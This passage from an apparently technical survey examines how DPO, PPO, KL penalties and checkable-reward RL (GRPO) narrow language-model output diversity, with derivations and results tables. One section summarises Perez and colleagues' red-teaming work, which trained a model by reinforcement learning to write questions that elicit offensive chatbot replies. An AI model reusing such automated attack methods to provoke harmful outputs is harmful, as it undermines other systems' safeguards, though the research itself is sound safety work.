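*Mind the Gap* is the main source for the claim that DPO causes the steepest loss. It follows two model lineages, OLMo 7B from July 2024 and OLMo 2 7B, through their post-training stages. For each of its 53 Reddit prompts, every checkpoint generated 50 stories of up to 500 tokens at temperature 1. Each story continued the first 20 tokens of a different human story, because without such an opening the base models often produced text that was repetitive or not a story.

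Three of the measures, which compare stories written for the same prompt, declined with each successive stage: Vendi scores on word sequences and on embeddings, and an entropy measure on embeddings. The evidence that DPO narrows outputs comes mainly from two other measures, which pool the stories for all prompts and compare them with the human ones. *Recall* is the share of human stories that fall within the range of the model's stories, and MAUVE measures how close the two distributions are. Both dropped much more at DPO than at SFT. The later stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards had little effect.

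Recall and MAUVE fall whenever a model's stories move away from human writing, even if the stories differ from one another as much as before. A model that learned a polished house style from DPO would score badly on both. MAUVE also combines quality with diversity, as the paper acknowledges. So the evidence that DPO moved the stories away from the range of human ones is stronger than the evidence that it caused most of the per-input loss of diversity.

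The different openings also complicate the per-prompt measures because they add some variety that doesn't come from the model. A checkpoint that would write nearly the same story every time therefore looks more varied than it is. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, who sampled repeatedly from identical prompts, attributed most of the loss of variety in OLMo 2 7B to SFT and much less to DPO. Their prompts and measure also differed, so the openings are only one possible reason for the disagreement.

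### DPO and PPO from the same SFT checkpoint

The domain-shift study by Karouzos and colleagues is the most direct comparison, because they applied DPO to the same four SFT checkpoints as PPO. In the first three cases, the preferences were human judgments of Reddit summaries. In the fourth, the preferred answers were a larger Llama model's news summaries, and the rejected ones were the original human summaries. The diversity scores are again for summaries of news articles, but the win rates are for summaries of Reddit posts.

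| SFT data | Semantic diversity, SFT | DPO | PPO | Reddit win rate, SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 60% | 90% |
| Reddit and news summaries | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 62% | 88% |
| News summaries | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 66% | 68% |
| News summaries by a larger Llama model | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 96% | 96% |

After SFT on Reddit summaries, DPO and PPO each removed about half of the semantic diversity, with only a small gap between them. But PPO reduced the variety of wording more, with an EAD of 0.63 compared with 0.75 for DPO. DPO reduced NLI diversity from 1.08 to 0.95, while PPO barely changed it, so DPO's summaries of the same article were more likely to entail one another.

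The methods differ most clearly in the fourth case. The preferred answers in DPO's pairs came from the teacher that the SFT model had already learned to imitate, so the pairs did not push it towards a different style. Karouzos and colleagues found that summaries by models trained on this data often opened with the teacher's stock phrase, "The article discusses", whether the subject was food trends, a Greek island or video technology in football. PPO instead trains on the model's own samples, and its outputs were three times as diverse as DPO's.

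Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim (2024), in *GDPO*, also found more diversity after PPO than after DPO. They trained OPT models on Anthropic's dialogue preferences (about 170,000 pairs) and measured the average embedding distance between sampled answers. This score, multiplied by 100, was 54.6 after SFT, 51.2 after PPO and 35.3 after DPO. DPO thus reduced diversity by about a third from the SFT level, and PPO by about 6%. Increasing DPO's sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5 raised the score to 50.8 but lowered the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to the reference from 51.8% to 20.6%.

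Answer length may explain part of this gap. DPO's answers averaged 176 tokens, compared with 75 for SFT and 80 for PPO. The embedding of a long answer blends many sentences on the same topic, so two long answers can look more alike than two short ones even if their details differ. Kwon and colleagues did not compare answers of equal length.

Training settings also differ between methods. Karouzos and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for DPO than for PPO. KTO, another offline method, learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad. It kept a semantic diversity of 0.41 after SFT on Reddit summaries, compared with 0.24 for DPO. But KTO's learning rate was more than twelve times lower than DPO's, and this, rather than the loss, could account for much of the difference. PPO training was also unstable in this study, which makes the comparison between DPO and PPO even less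 reliable. Together, these comparisons do not establish that either DPO or PPO generally narrows outputs more.

### Where DPO removed nothing

DPO left semantic diversity unchanged in two of the four cases in the domain-shift study. After SFT on the larger Llama model's summaries, the diversity score was already 0.07, so DPO could hardly reduce it further.

DPO had more room to reduce diversity after SFT on human-written news summaries, where the model scored 0.30, but it barely changed the model. The win rate rose by less than two points on Reddit posts and by about two on news, and none of the three diversity measures changed. Two other offline methods, KTO and ORPO, gave the same diversity scores. When Karouzos and colleagues added a round of SFT on Reddit summaries before DPO, the Reddit win rate reached 92% instead of 68%. The Reddit preferences apparently had little effect on a model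 that had not first learned to summarize Reddit posts. The unchanged diversity is therefore weak evidence that DPO preserves variety, because DPO barely changed the win rate either.

In the Olmo 3 study, Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO slightly raised diversity in a few cases, on three mathematics and programming tasks in the Think lineage and on the grade-school problems of GSM8K in the Instruct lineage. They suggest that DPO can partly correct a distribution that SFT has collapsed. On GSM8K, SFT had left Think with only 36% of the base model's semantic diversity. Their suggestion fits the calculation above, in which preferences for a rare approach widen a narrow model. However, more varied answers to a mathematics problem may simply include more wrong ones.

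The models that lost no diversity therefore had little left to lose, or DPO had barely changed them. The SFT model's diversity limits how much DPO can remove, but the loss also depends on how far the preference data move the model. In the domain-shift study, two SFT checkpoints had almost the same diversity score on news articles, 0.31 and 0.30. DPO reduced the first to 0.21 while raising its Reddit win rate by 26 points, and left the second at 0.30.

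## The KL penalty and the number of training steps

The amount of diversity that preference training removes depends partly on how far it moves the model from its starting point. In reinforcement learning, developers can limit that movement mainly by raising β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, or by stopping training sooner. In theory, either should preserve diversity, but experiments on β contradict one another, and few studies have measured diversity at successive points in preference training.

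### The best possible model for a given penalty

Earlier sections used the formula for the model that best balances reward against the KL penalty. Its derivation is short. For one prompt, with the sums running over all possible answers, training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Define the candidate solution as

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

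where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, and substituting the result into $J$ cancels the reference probabilities, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise. So $\pi^*$ maximises the KL-penalised objective, and training on that objective moves the model towards $\pi^*$.

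Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5.

| β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Effective number of answers | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 2.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.002 | 1.6 | 0.30 |
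| 0.02 | 0.996 | 0.004 | Almost 0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

At β = 1, the best model is close to the reference model. At β = 0.02 it almost always gives the first answer, although the second has a reward only 0.1 lower. The ratio of two answers' probabilities shows why:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

The reward gap is divided by β inside an exponential, so a gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by 1.1 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.02. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that at β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the same gap multiplies the ratio by about $10^{43}$.

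A reward gap of 0.1 may be only noise. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap this size means raters choose the first answer over the second 52.5% of the time, and a reward model trained on a few labels per item could easily produce it by chance. If errors had swapped the rewards, giving the first answer 0.9 and the second 1.0, the best model at β = 0.02 would give the second answer 99% of the time. At β = 1, the same swap would only lower the first answer's probability from 0.56 to 0.52.

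The formula depends on the reward only through $r/\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.05 can therefore be a strong penalty with one reward model and a weak one with another, which makes values of β from different studies hard to compare.

### The limits of a large penalty

As β grows, $e^{r/\beta}$ approaches 1 for every answer, and the best model approaches the reference model. If SFT has already removed most of the base model's variety, a KL penalty towards the SFT checkpoint will therefore not restore it, however large β is.

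A moderate β can give more variety than either extreme. GX-Chen and colleagues describe two good answers with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, where the reference model is 6.7 times as likely to give the lower-reward answer. At β = 0.132 the best model gives both equally often. Above that value it gives the lower-reward answer more often, and below it the higher-reward one. As β becomes very large, diversity always approaches the reference model's level.

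The KL penalty holds on to the reference model's preferences as well as its variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits it into two terms:

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The KL penalty has two terms. One rewards entropy in the trained model, which favours varied answers. The other favours answers that already have a high probability under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 99% of the time and answer B 1%, and 60% of raters prefer B. With β = 1 and a reward model that matches the raters exactly, the model that maximises the training objective still gives A 98.5% of the time. If the penalty had only the entropy term, that model would give A 40% of the time and B 60%, the same as the raters.

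Preference collapse occurs when a model nearly stops giving the answers that a minority prefers. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues (2024) attribute it to amplification by the KL penalty. In the example, the reference model's 99 to 1 preference for A outweighs the raters' preference for B. If the raters had preferred A, the reference model's preference would have amplified theirs in the same way.

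Slocum and colleagues (2025) propose weighting the entropy term separately from the rest of the penalty. With weight $\tau$ on entropy and $\lambda$ on the reference term, the best model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\lambda/\tau}\,e^{r/\tau}$. The ordinary penalty is the case where both weights equal β. In the three-answer example, an ordinary penalty with β = 0.1 gave probabilities of 0.82, 0.18 and 0.002. Keeping $\lambda$ at 0.1 and raising $\tau$ to 0.2 gives 0.66, 0.31 and 0.03. The second answer becomes more likely, but the much worse third answer becomes about 15 times as likely, so the extra variety lowers quality somewhat.

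### Whether the target or the training narrows the model

Researchers disagree about whether a small β narrows outputs because the model that maximises the training objective is itself narrow or because training fails to reach a more varied one. GX-Chen and colleagues take the first view, writing in the conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) that the objective induces collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

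*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the KL penalty prevents collapse. It bases this on a proof that the best model gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference model does. The proof is correct, but an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will in practice never appear in a sample.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, take the second view. They argue that reinforcement learning implicitly minimizes a reverse KL divergence, here $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, which lets a model concentrate on some of the target's likely answers and neglect others. GX-Chen and colleagues reply to this kind of argument with a simple experiment. When they fitted a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, minimizing the reverse KL divergence placed the curve on one peak.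 A model that could represent both peaks recovered both. They argue that the direction of the divergence therefore matters little for a flexible model such as a language model.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers models that are not flexible enough to reach their target. Suppose training can reach only two models. The first gives valid answers 95% of the time and diverges from the reference model by 0.5 nats. The second gives valid answers 96% of the time but repeats itself, and it diverges by 5 nats. If a valid answer earns a reward of 1, the repetitive model scores higher whenever β is below about 0.002. So when β is small, a slight gain in validity outweighs a large loss of variety. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

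Wang and colleagues proposed reversing the direction of the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues show that under this forward KL penalty the best model has probabilities $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is a constant above the highest reward. In the three-answer example, the first answer has a probability of 0.78 at β = 0.1 and 0.94 at β = 0.02, compared with 0.82 and 0.996 under the usual penalty. The forward penalty preserves somewhat more variety here, but a small β still makes one answer dominate.

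GX-Chen and colleagues tested their account by training Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted. They trained for 500 steps at several values of β between 0.001 and 0.03. With the ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one answer in all but one run, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred.

The formula explains only part of this result. When two answers earn equal rewards, the rewards cancel in the ratio of the answers' probabilities, so at every β the best model gives 1 and 2 in the same ratio as the starting model. If the starting model strongly preferred 1, a model that nearly always gives 1 is close to the best model. But a run that settled on 2 cannot have reached the best model, so training must also have contributed to the collapse.

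Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), raises the rewards of good answers to which the reference model gives low probability. It raises them just enough that the best model gives all answers above a quality threshold the same probability. In the three-answer example, with a threshold of 0.9 and β = 0.1, the first two answers would each have a probability of about 0.5. On the integer task, many MARA runs learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often.

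The results were weaker in an open-ended task, in which Qwen3-1.7B was trained on real user requests with a learned reward model. RLOO, like GRPO, scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

| Higher = more diverse | EAD (wording) | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
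| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered semantic diversity by about 12%, and MARA recovered none of that loss. MARA did increase the variety of wording. With the forward penalty, it also increased the number of distinct kinds of answer, but that gain over the starting model is less than twice its standard error. MARA may have failed to restore semantic diversity because it equalizes the probabilities of individual answers, many of which can mean nearly the same thing.

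### A larger penalty with less diversity

Kirk and colleagues tested whether changing β could trade quality against diversity. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, and measured win rates and diversity as in their main experiment. Higher penalties generally lowered the win rates. They also lowered per-input diversity, although the formula suggests they should raise it.

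The lower win rates are unsurprising, since a heavier penalty should keep the model closer to the SFT model, which had lower win rates than RLHF. The loss of diversity is harder to explain. The SFT model's summaries were much more varied than those of the RLHF model, so staying closer to the SFT model should have preserved more of that variety.

The formula also limits how far the best model can move. It must score at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero, so

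$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]}{\beta}$$

Kirk and colleagues plot the mean reward in their main run on an axis from −1 to 1. If the gain were as large as 2, the best model could have a KL divergence of up to 40 nats from the SFT model at β = 0.05, but only 2 nats at β = 1. Best-of-16 sampling shifts a model by roughly 2 nats, which is too little to turn varied summaries into near-copies. If the model at β = 1 lost much of its variety of wording, it probably moved more than 2 nats, in which case it scored worse on its training objective than the SFT model.

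The likeliest explanation is therefore that training did not reach the best model at high β. Why it fell short is a matter of conjecture:

- Kirk and colleagues describe no separate tuning for each β. They chose the learning rate for the main experiment, which used β = 0.05, and it may have been too high for a penalty 20 times larger.
- Their PPO training rescaled the advantages, which measure how much better each answer did than expected. At β = 1 the best model is close to the SFT model, so there is little left to learn and the advantages may be mostly noise. Rescaling would make that noise as large as a real signal, and PPO would go on reinforcing answers more or less at random.
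- A heavy penalty can destabilize training when the reference model is very certain. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) found that, as the reference policy's variance approached zero, the KL terms and the gradients exploded. Those experiments did not involve language models, though, and Kirk and colleagues' SFT model was not narrow overall.

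The trend could also be due to chance. The error bars in the sweep show variation across posts, not across training runs, and Kirk and colleagues do not mention repeating any run. However, they saw little variation between random seeds when they trained the OPT models with RLHF, so chance seems less likely to explain the whole trend. The frozen layers are also an unlikely cause. Freezing limits which models PPO can reach, but PPO started from the SFT model, and at high β the target lies close to that model.

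The sweep is good evidence that raising β does not reliably preserve diversity in practice. It is weak evidence against the formula, because the formula describes the end point of successful training.

### A sweep that followed the theory

An earlier experiment found the expected pattern. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to write questions that make a chatbot give offensive replies. They first fine-tuned it for one epoch on questions that had already drawn such replies, then used reinforcement learning to raise a classifier's estimate of how offensive the chatbot's reply was.

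Their loss was a weighted average, with weight α on the KL penalty and 1 − α on the reinforcement learning loss. The ratio α/(1 − α) corresponds to β, and was about 0.43, 0.54 and 0.67 for the three values of α they tested.

| Model | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (higher = less diverse) | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| After SFT | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
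| RL, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| RL, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| RL, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |

At α = 0.4, the questions were almost as varied as after SFT and drew offensive replies more often. At α = 0.3, the success rate tripled but variety collapsed. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of the questions, mostly in variants of asking what someone would do if they were invisible. The model received the same short prompt every time, so the table measures per-input diversity, which fell as β rose in the sweep by Kirk and colleagues.

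Reducing α/(1 − α) by about a third therefore took the model from almost no loss of variety to a severe loss. A developer who tested only values below this range could conclude that the penalty has no effect on diversity, and one who tested only values above it could conclude that reinforcement learning does not reduce it.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify why they disagree. Perez and colleagues used a much larger model, a different algorithm and a classifier's score as the reward. They added the KL penalty directly to the loss, whereas Kirk and colleagues subtracted it from the reward, where the rescaling of advantages affects it. Perez and colleagues also tested three settings over a much narrower range than Kirk and colleagues, whose settings spanned a factor of 100. Both measures of variety in the table moved together, as did two others in the paper, so the pattern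 does not depend on one measure.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward pushes a model towards collapse, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning. *SAGE* (2026) notes that when rewards are checkable, weakening the penalty can sometimes widen the range of solutions a model finds instead, but often makes training unstable.

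### How a model moves during training

The formula for the best model does not include the number of training steps, but real training stops after a fixed number. An idealized version of policy optimization shows how the two are related. At each step, it multiplies every answer's probability by a factor that depends on the reward minus the penalty:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\eta\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]\Big)$$

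Here $\eta$ is the step size. If training starts from the reference model, the model after $t$ steps is

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s_t r(y)}, \qquad s_t = \frac{1-(1-\eta\beta)^t}{\beta}$$

This has the same form as the best model, with $s_t$ in place of $1/\beta$. If $\eta\beta$ is below 1, $s_t$ rises towards $1/\beta$ as training continues. Without a penalty, $s_t$ is $\eta t$, which grows without limit. The table applies this to the three-answer example with a step size of 0.1.

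| Steps | Mean reward, no penalty | Effective number of answers, no penalty | KL, no penalty (nats) | KL, β = 0.1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.6 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.6 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

The model's divergence from the reference model levels off with a KL penalty, but without one it keeps growing until the model gives only the answer with the highest reward. The last 400 steps without a penalty raise the mean reward by just 0.02 but remove nearly all the remaining variety in the outputs.

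In this idealized setting, stopping early has the same effect as using a larger β. Training for 100 steps without a penalty gives the same model as training to convergence with β = 0.1, and training for 10 steps gives the same model as β = 1. So when a stage uses no KL penalty, as in the final stage of Olmo 3, the number and size of the steps determine much of how far the model moves.

### When the reward stops rising

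Kirk and colleagues ran PPO for 750 steps but judged that training had converged by about step 250. The model therefore wrote roughly 128,000 of its 192,000 training summaries after that point. The researchers plotted the KL divergence and the reward over the whole run but reported diversity only for finished models, so it is unclear how much variety the last 500 steps removed.

Those steps would have done little harm if the model had reached a stable point, but a flat reward curve is poor evidence of stability when β is small. At β = 0.05, one additional nat of divergence adds only 0.05 to the penalty, so PPO can move the model by a nat if the reward rises by slightly more than 0.05. Such a gain would be hard to see on an axis from −1 to 1. A developer who wants to preserve diversity should therefore watch the KL divergence as well as the reward, and stop training when further divergence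 brings little improvement in quality.

The answers may also stop improving while the reward keeps rising. Kirk and colleagues chose β = 0.05 partly to limit this *overoptimization*. The reward model's errors make it more likely late in training, when the language model has stopped giving clearly bad answers and its remaining answers are mostly similar in quality. Late steps would then narrow the model onto answers that are no better than the ones it stops giving. This prediction follows from the earlier example of a noisy reward model, but no experiment described here has tested it.

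### Repeated passes in DPO

DPO has no separate KL term, so β and the number of epochs interact differently. As the earlier calculation for a single pair showed, DPO with a small β keeps changing a pair's probabilities until they are far from their reference values. Repeated passes over the same pairs can therefore keep changing the model for a long time.

If 75% of raters prefer the same kind of answer across many similar pairs, a gap of $1.10/\beta$ between the two answers' log-ratios fits their choices. This gap is 11 nats at β = 0.1 and 1.1 nats at β = 1. A gap of 11 nats means that the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one are about 60,000 times what they were in the reference model. One epoch may stop well short of this gap, and further epochs would move the model closer to it.

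This calculation suggests that more DPO epochs should narrow outputs, particularly when β is small. But the loss does not determine how the model spreads its probability over answers outside the pairs, so the size and even the direction of the effect could vary with the data. The diversity scores in the DPO comparisons described earlier are for finished models, so they give no direct evidence on this. Dang and colleagues measured diversity over successive epochs, but in SFT, which uses a different loss and different data.

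### Whether early stopping can replace a larger penalty

Early stopping is equivalent to a larger β only if the update treats every answer separately and in proportion to its current probability. Real training adjusts weights that all prompts share. The model may reach its target on some prompts within a few steps while barely changing on others, so early stopping leaves it at a different distance from the target on each prompt. A KL penalty sets a target for every prompt, and the model can approach each one at a different speed.

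Ordinary gradient updates can also favour an answer that the model already gives often over an equally rewarded but rarer one, because the more frequent answer receives more updates. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses this in a simplified model of training with checkable rewards and no KL penalty. In that model, if one kind of correct answer starts out more likely than the others, it eventually takes all the probability, even though the reward does not favour it. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post, also attributes the problem to the update rule and proposes one that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement.

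When two answers are equally good, early stopping limits how much more likely the more common one becomes relative to the other, but it doesn't reverse the change. A KL penalty pulls the ratio of their probabilities back towards the reference model's throughout training, if it is strong enough to overcome the drift towards the more common answer.

GX-Chen and colleagues varied the two settings together in their integer task. They saved checkpoints at different points in training, for values of β from 0.001 to 0.1, and plotted each checkpoint's reward against the entropy of its valid answers. For a given reward, MARA reached higher entropy than ordinary training with either direction of the KL penalty. No combination of β and stopping point in the sweep let ordinary training match MARA's best results. However, the task had only two correct answers, each about one token long, and a model writing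 long answers with a learned reward could behave differently.

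## Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

A learned reward model can narrow outputs by giving equally good answers different scores. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards (RLVR) removes that cause, because an automatic check gives every correct answer the same reward. Most experiments still find a loss of diversity at this stage, but researchers disagree about how large the loss is and whether it limits which problems a model can solve.

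### A pass or fail reward

The reward is usually 1 for an answer that passes the check and 0 otherwise. In mathematics the check covers only the final answer, not the reasoning. A solution by algebra and a solution with a diagram both earn 1 if they end in the right number, and so does a faulty argument that reaches that number by luck.

In theory, a KL penalty would preserve the variety of correct answers, because the model that best balances reward against the penalty gives equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as the reference model. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by algebra in 10% of attempts and with a diagram in 5%, and fails in the other 85%. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the best model almost never fails, and it still uses algebra twice as often as diagrams.

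Many recipes drop the KL penalty at this stage, as Olmo 3's did. Without it, a model that always uses algebra gets the same reward as one that mixes the two methods, so which model training produces depends on the update rule rather than the reward.

### One GRPO update

Most of the experiments below use GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper alternative to PPO. PPO trains a second model to predict how well an answer should score, whereas GRPO uses the average score of a group of answers. For each prompt, the current model writes a group of answers, often eight, and the check scores them. Each answer's advantage is

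$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

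GRPO treats all correct answers in a group alike, but it still reinforces the more common method more often. In the example above, 39% of the first groups of eight contain a correct algebra solution and no diagram solution, while 16% contain a correct diagram solution and no algebra solution. The table shows the effect of applying the average GRPO update in small steps, with each method treated as a single choice whose score the update changes directly.

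| Attempts that succeed | Algebra's share of correct solutions | Chance that an attempt is a correct diagram solution |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (start) | 67% | 5% |
| 50% | 76% | 12% |
| 90% | 88% | 11% |
| 99% | 96% | 4% |

Correct diagram solutions become more common at first, because the model makes fewer errors, then rarer once few errors remain and algebra keeps gaining. Real updates are larger and depend on chance, so a few early groups with only diagram solutions could put diagrams ahead instead.

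### What can lose diversity

Solutions to a mathematics problem can vary in their final answers or in their reasoning. For example, eight solutions might use four methods and all reach the same answer, or use one method and reach four answers because of different mistakes. Pass@k measures only whether at least one of k solutions has the right final answer. The number of distinct final answers falls as accuracy rises, since a problem usually has one right answer, so a lower count is not in itself a loss. Open-ended text, such as a story, has no final answer to check, so its diversity has to be measured by wording or meaning.

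### Base models at large sample budgets

The best-known evidence that RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems, at temperature 0.6. In mathematics they used Qwen2.5 and Llama models that other researchers had trained with GRPO directly from the base model, so no SFT or DPO stage could have caused the narrowing in those comparisons.

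The RLVR models were better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also trained their own models on 2,000 competition-level problems. Pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell progressively. After RLVR, more problems had success rates near 100%, but more also had a success rate of zero, much like the split that Dang and colleagues found during SFT.

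Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's pass@k when it samples many answers. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid argument for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base model's advantage on these problems, though the sample is small.

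Raising the RLVR model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's recovered only a little pass@k, so the model had lost more than randomness. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. The penalty also failed to preserve diversity in the sweep by Kirk and colleagues.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but does not add new ones. By contrast, they found that a Qwen model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, by fine-tuning on its reasoning, had higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested. SFT on a strong teacher's outputs can thus extend the range of problems a model solves, even if its answers become more alike.

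### Answers to unsolved questions

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) tracks diversity throughout training rather than comparing only the first and last checkpoints, which would not show when diversity disappears. GRPO samples several answers to every training question in each epoch, so after ten epochs with 16 answers each, the model has made 160 attempts per question. The study compares the attempts accumulated during training with the same number from the unchanged starting model. It does this for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Qwen2.5 7B base model, on 7,500 easier problems and 3,840 harder ones.

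At first, the models in training solved new questions faster than the starting models, but by the end they had solved fewer questions with the same number of attempts. They had also produced fewer distinct final answers, even on questions they had not yet solved.

That last result is surprising because GRPO makes no update from a group of answers that are all wrong. If training on one question did not affect the others, the model would keep answering unsolved questions as it did at the start. Song and colleagues infer that the narrowing spreads from solved questions, presumably through the weights that all questions share. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this account, in which training shifts probability among strategies that many problems share. When different problems need different strategies, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate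 on some problem.

The trained model and the starting model leave different questions unsolved, so part of the gap could reflect the difference in questions. Still, a model that makes fewer distinct guesses on an unsolved question has fewer chances of getting it right.

Song and colleagues also tried a penalty for repeating a final answer within a group. At step 400, groups of eight answers to unsolved questions contained 5.4 distinct answers with the penalty and 4.8 with ordinary GRPO. On solved questions, both methods gave about 2.3 distinct answers. The penalty also improved pass@k at large k, so the repetition was partly avoidable.

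### Whether the crossing is real

Two pass@k curves can appear to cross by chance. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so an accident of sampling can shift a long stretch of the curve. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, counts a crossing as real only if the RLVR model is significantly ahead at some small k and significantly behind at some larger one. Yang tested nine public RLVR models, including four from the study by Yue and colleagues, with the limits on answer length that earlier work had used. The curves for all four of those models crossed between 25 and 74 attempts, but only one met the criterion, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for multiple tests.

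Many of these tests had too little statistical power to detect a small loss, so they do not show that RLVR is harmless. Length limits also matter, because an answer that the limit cuts off counts as wrong, and base models tend to write longer answers. Yang tested one 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepScaleR, on the same 1,000 problems with three limits:

| Token limit | Starting model's answers cut off | RLVR model's answers cut off | Does the RLVR model fall behind? |
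|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 30.6% | 12.2% | No |
| 16k | 15.5% | 1.9% | Apparently, but without statistical support |
| 32k | 5.6% | 0.4% | Yes, with statistical support |

On 1,060 new competition problems at the 32k limit, DeepScaleR and another 1.5-billion-parameter model fell about two points behind their shared starting model at 128 attempts. A tighter limit hid this loss. The results did not support a loss for two seven-billion-parameter models. All four had started from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rather than plain base models.

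The losses came from very few problems. For each of the two smaller models, the starting model had solved 33 problems (3%) that the RLVR model never solved in 128 attempts. Without those 33, neither RLVR model fell behind its starting model. On them, the RLVR models mostly repeated one wrong answer, often the starting model's most common mistake. Other equally hard problems became much easier. One starting model had solved each of two problems 14 times in 128 attempts, and after RLVR it solved the first 105 times and the second never. RLVR therefore made the models consistently right on some hard problems and consistently wrong on a few others, rather than weaker on hard problems in general.

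### GRPO and SFT from the same base model

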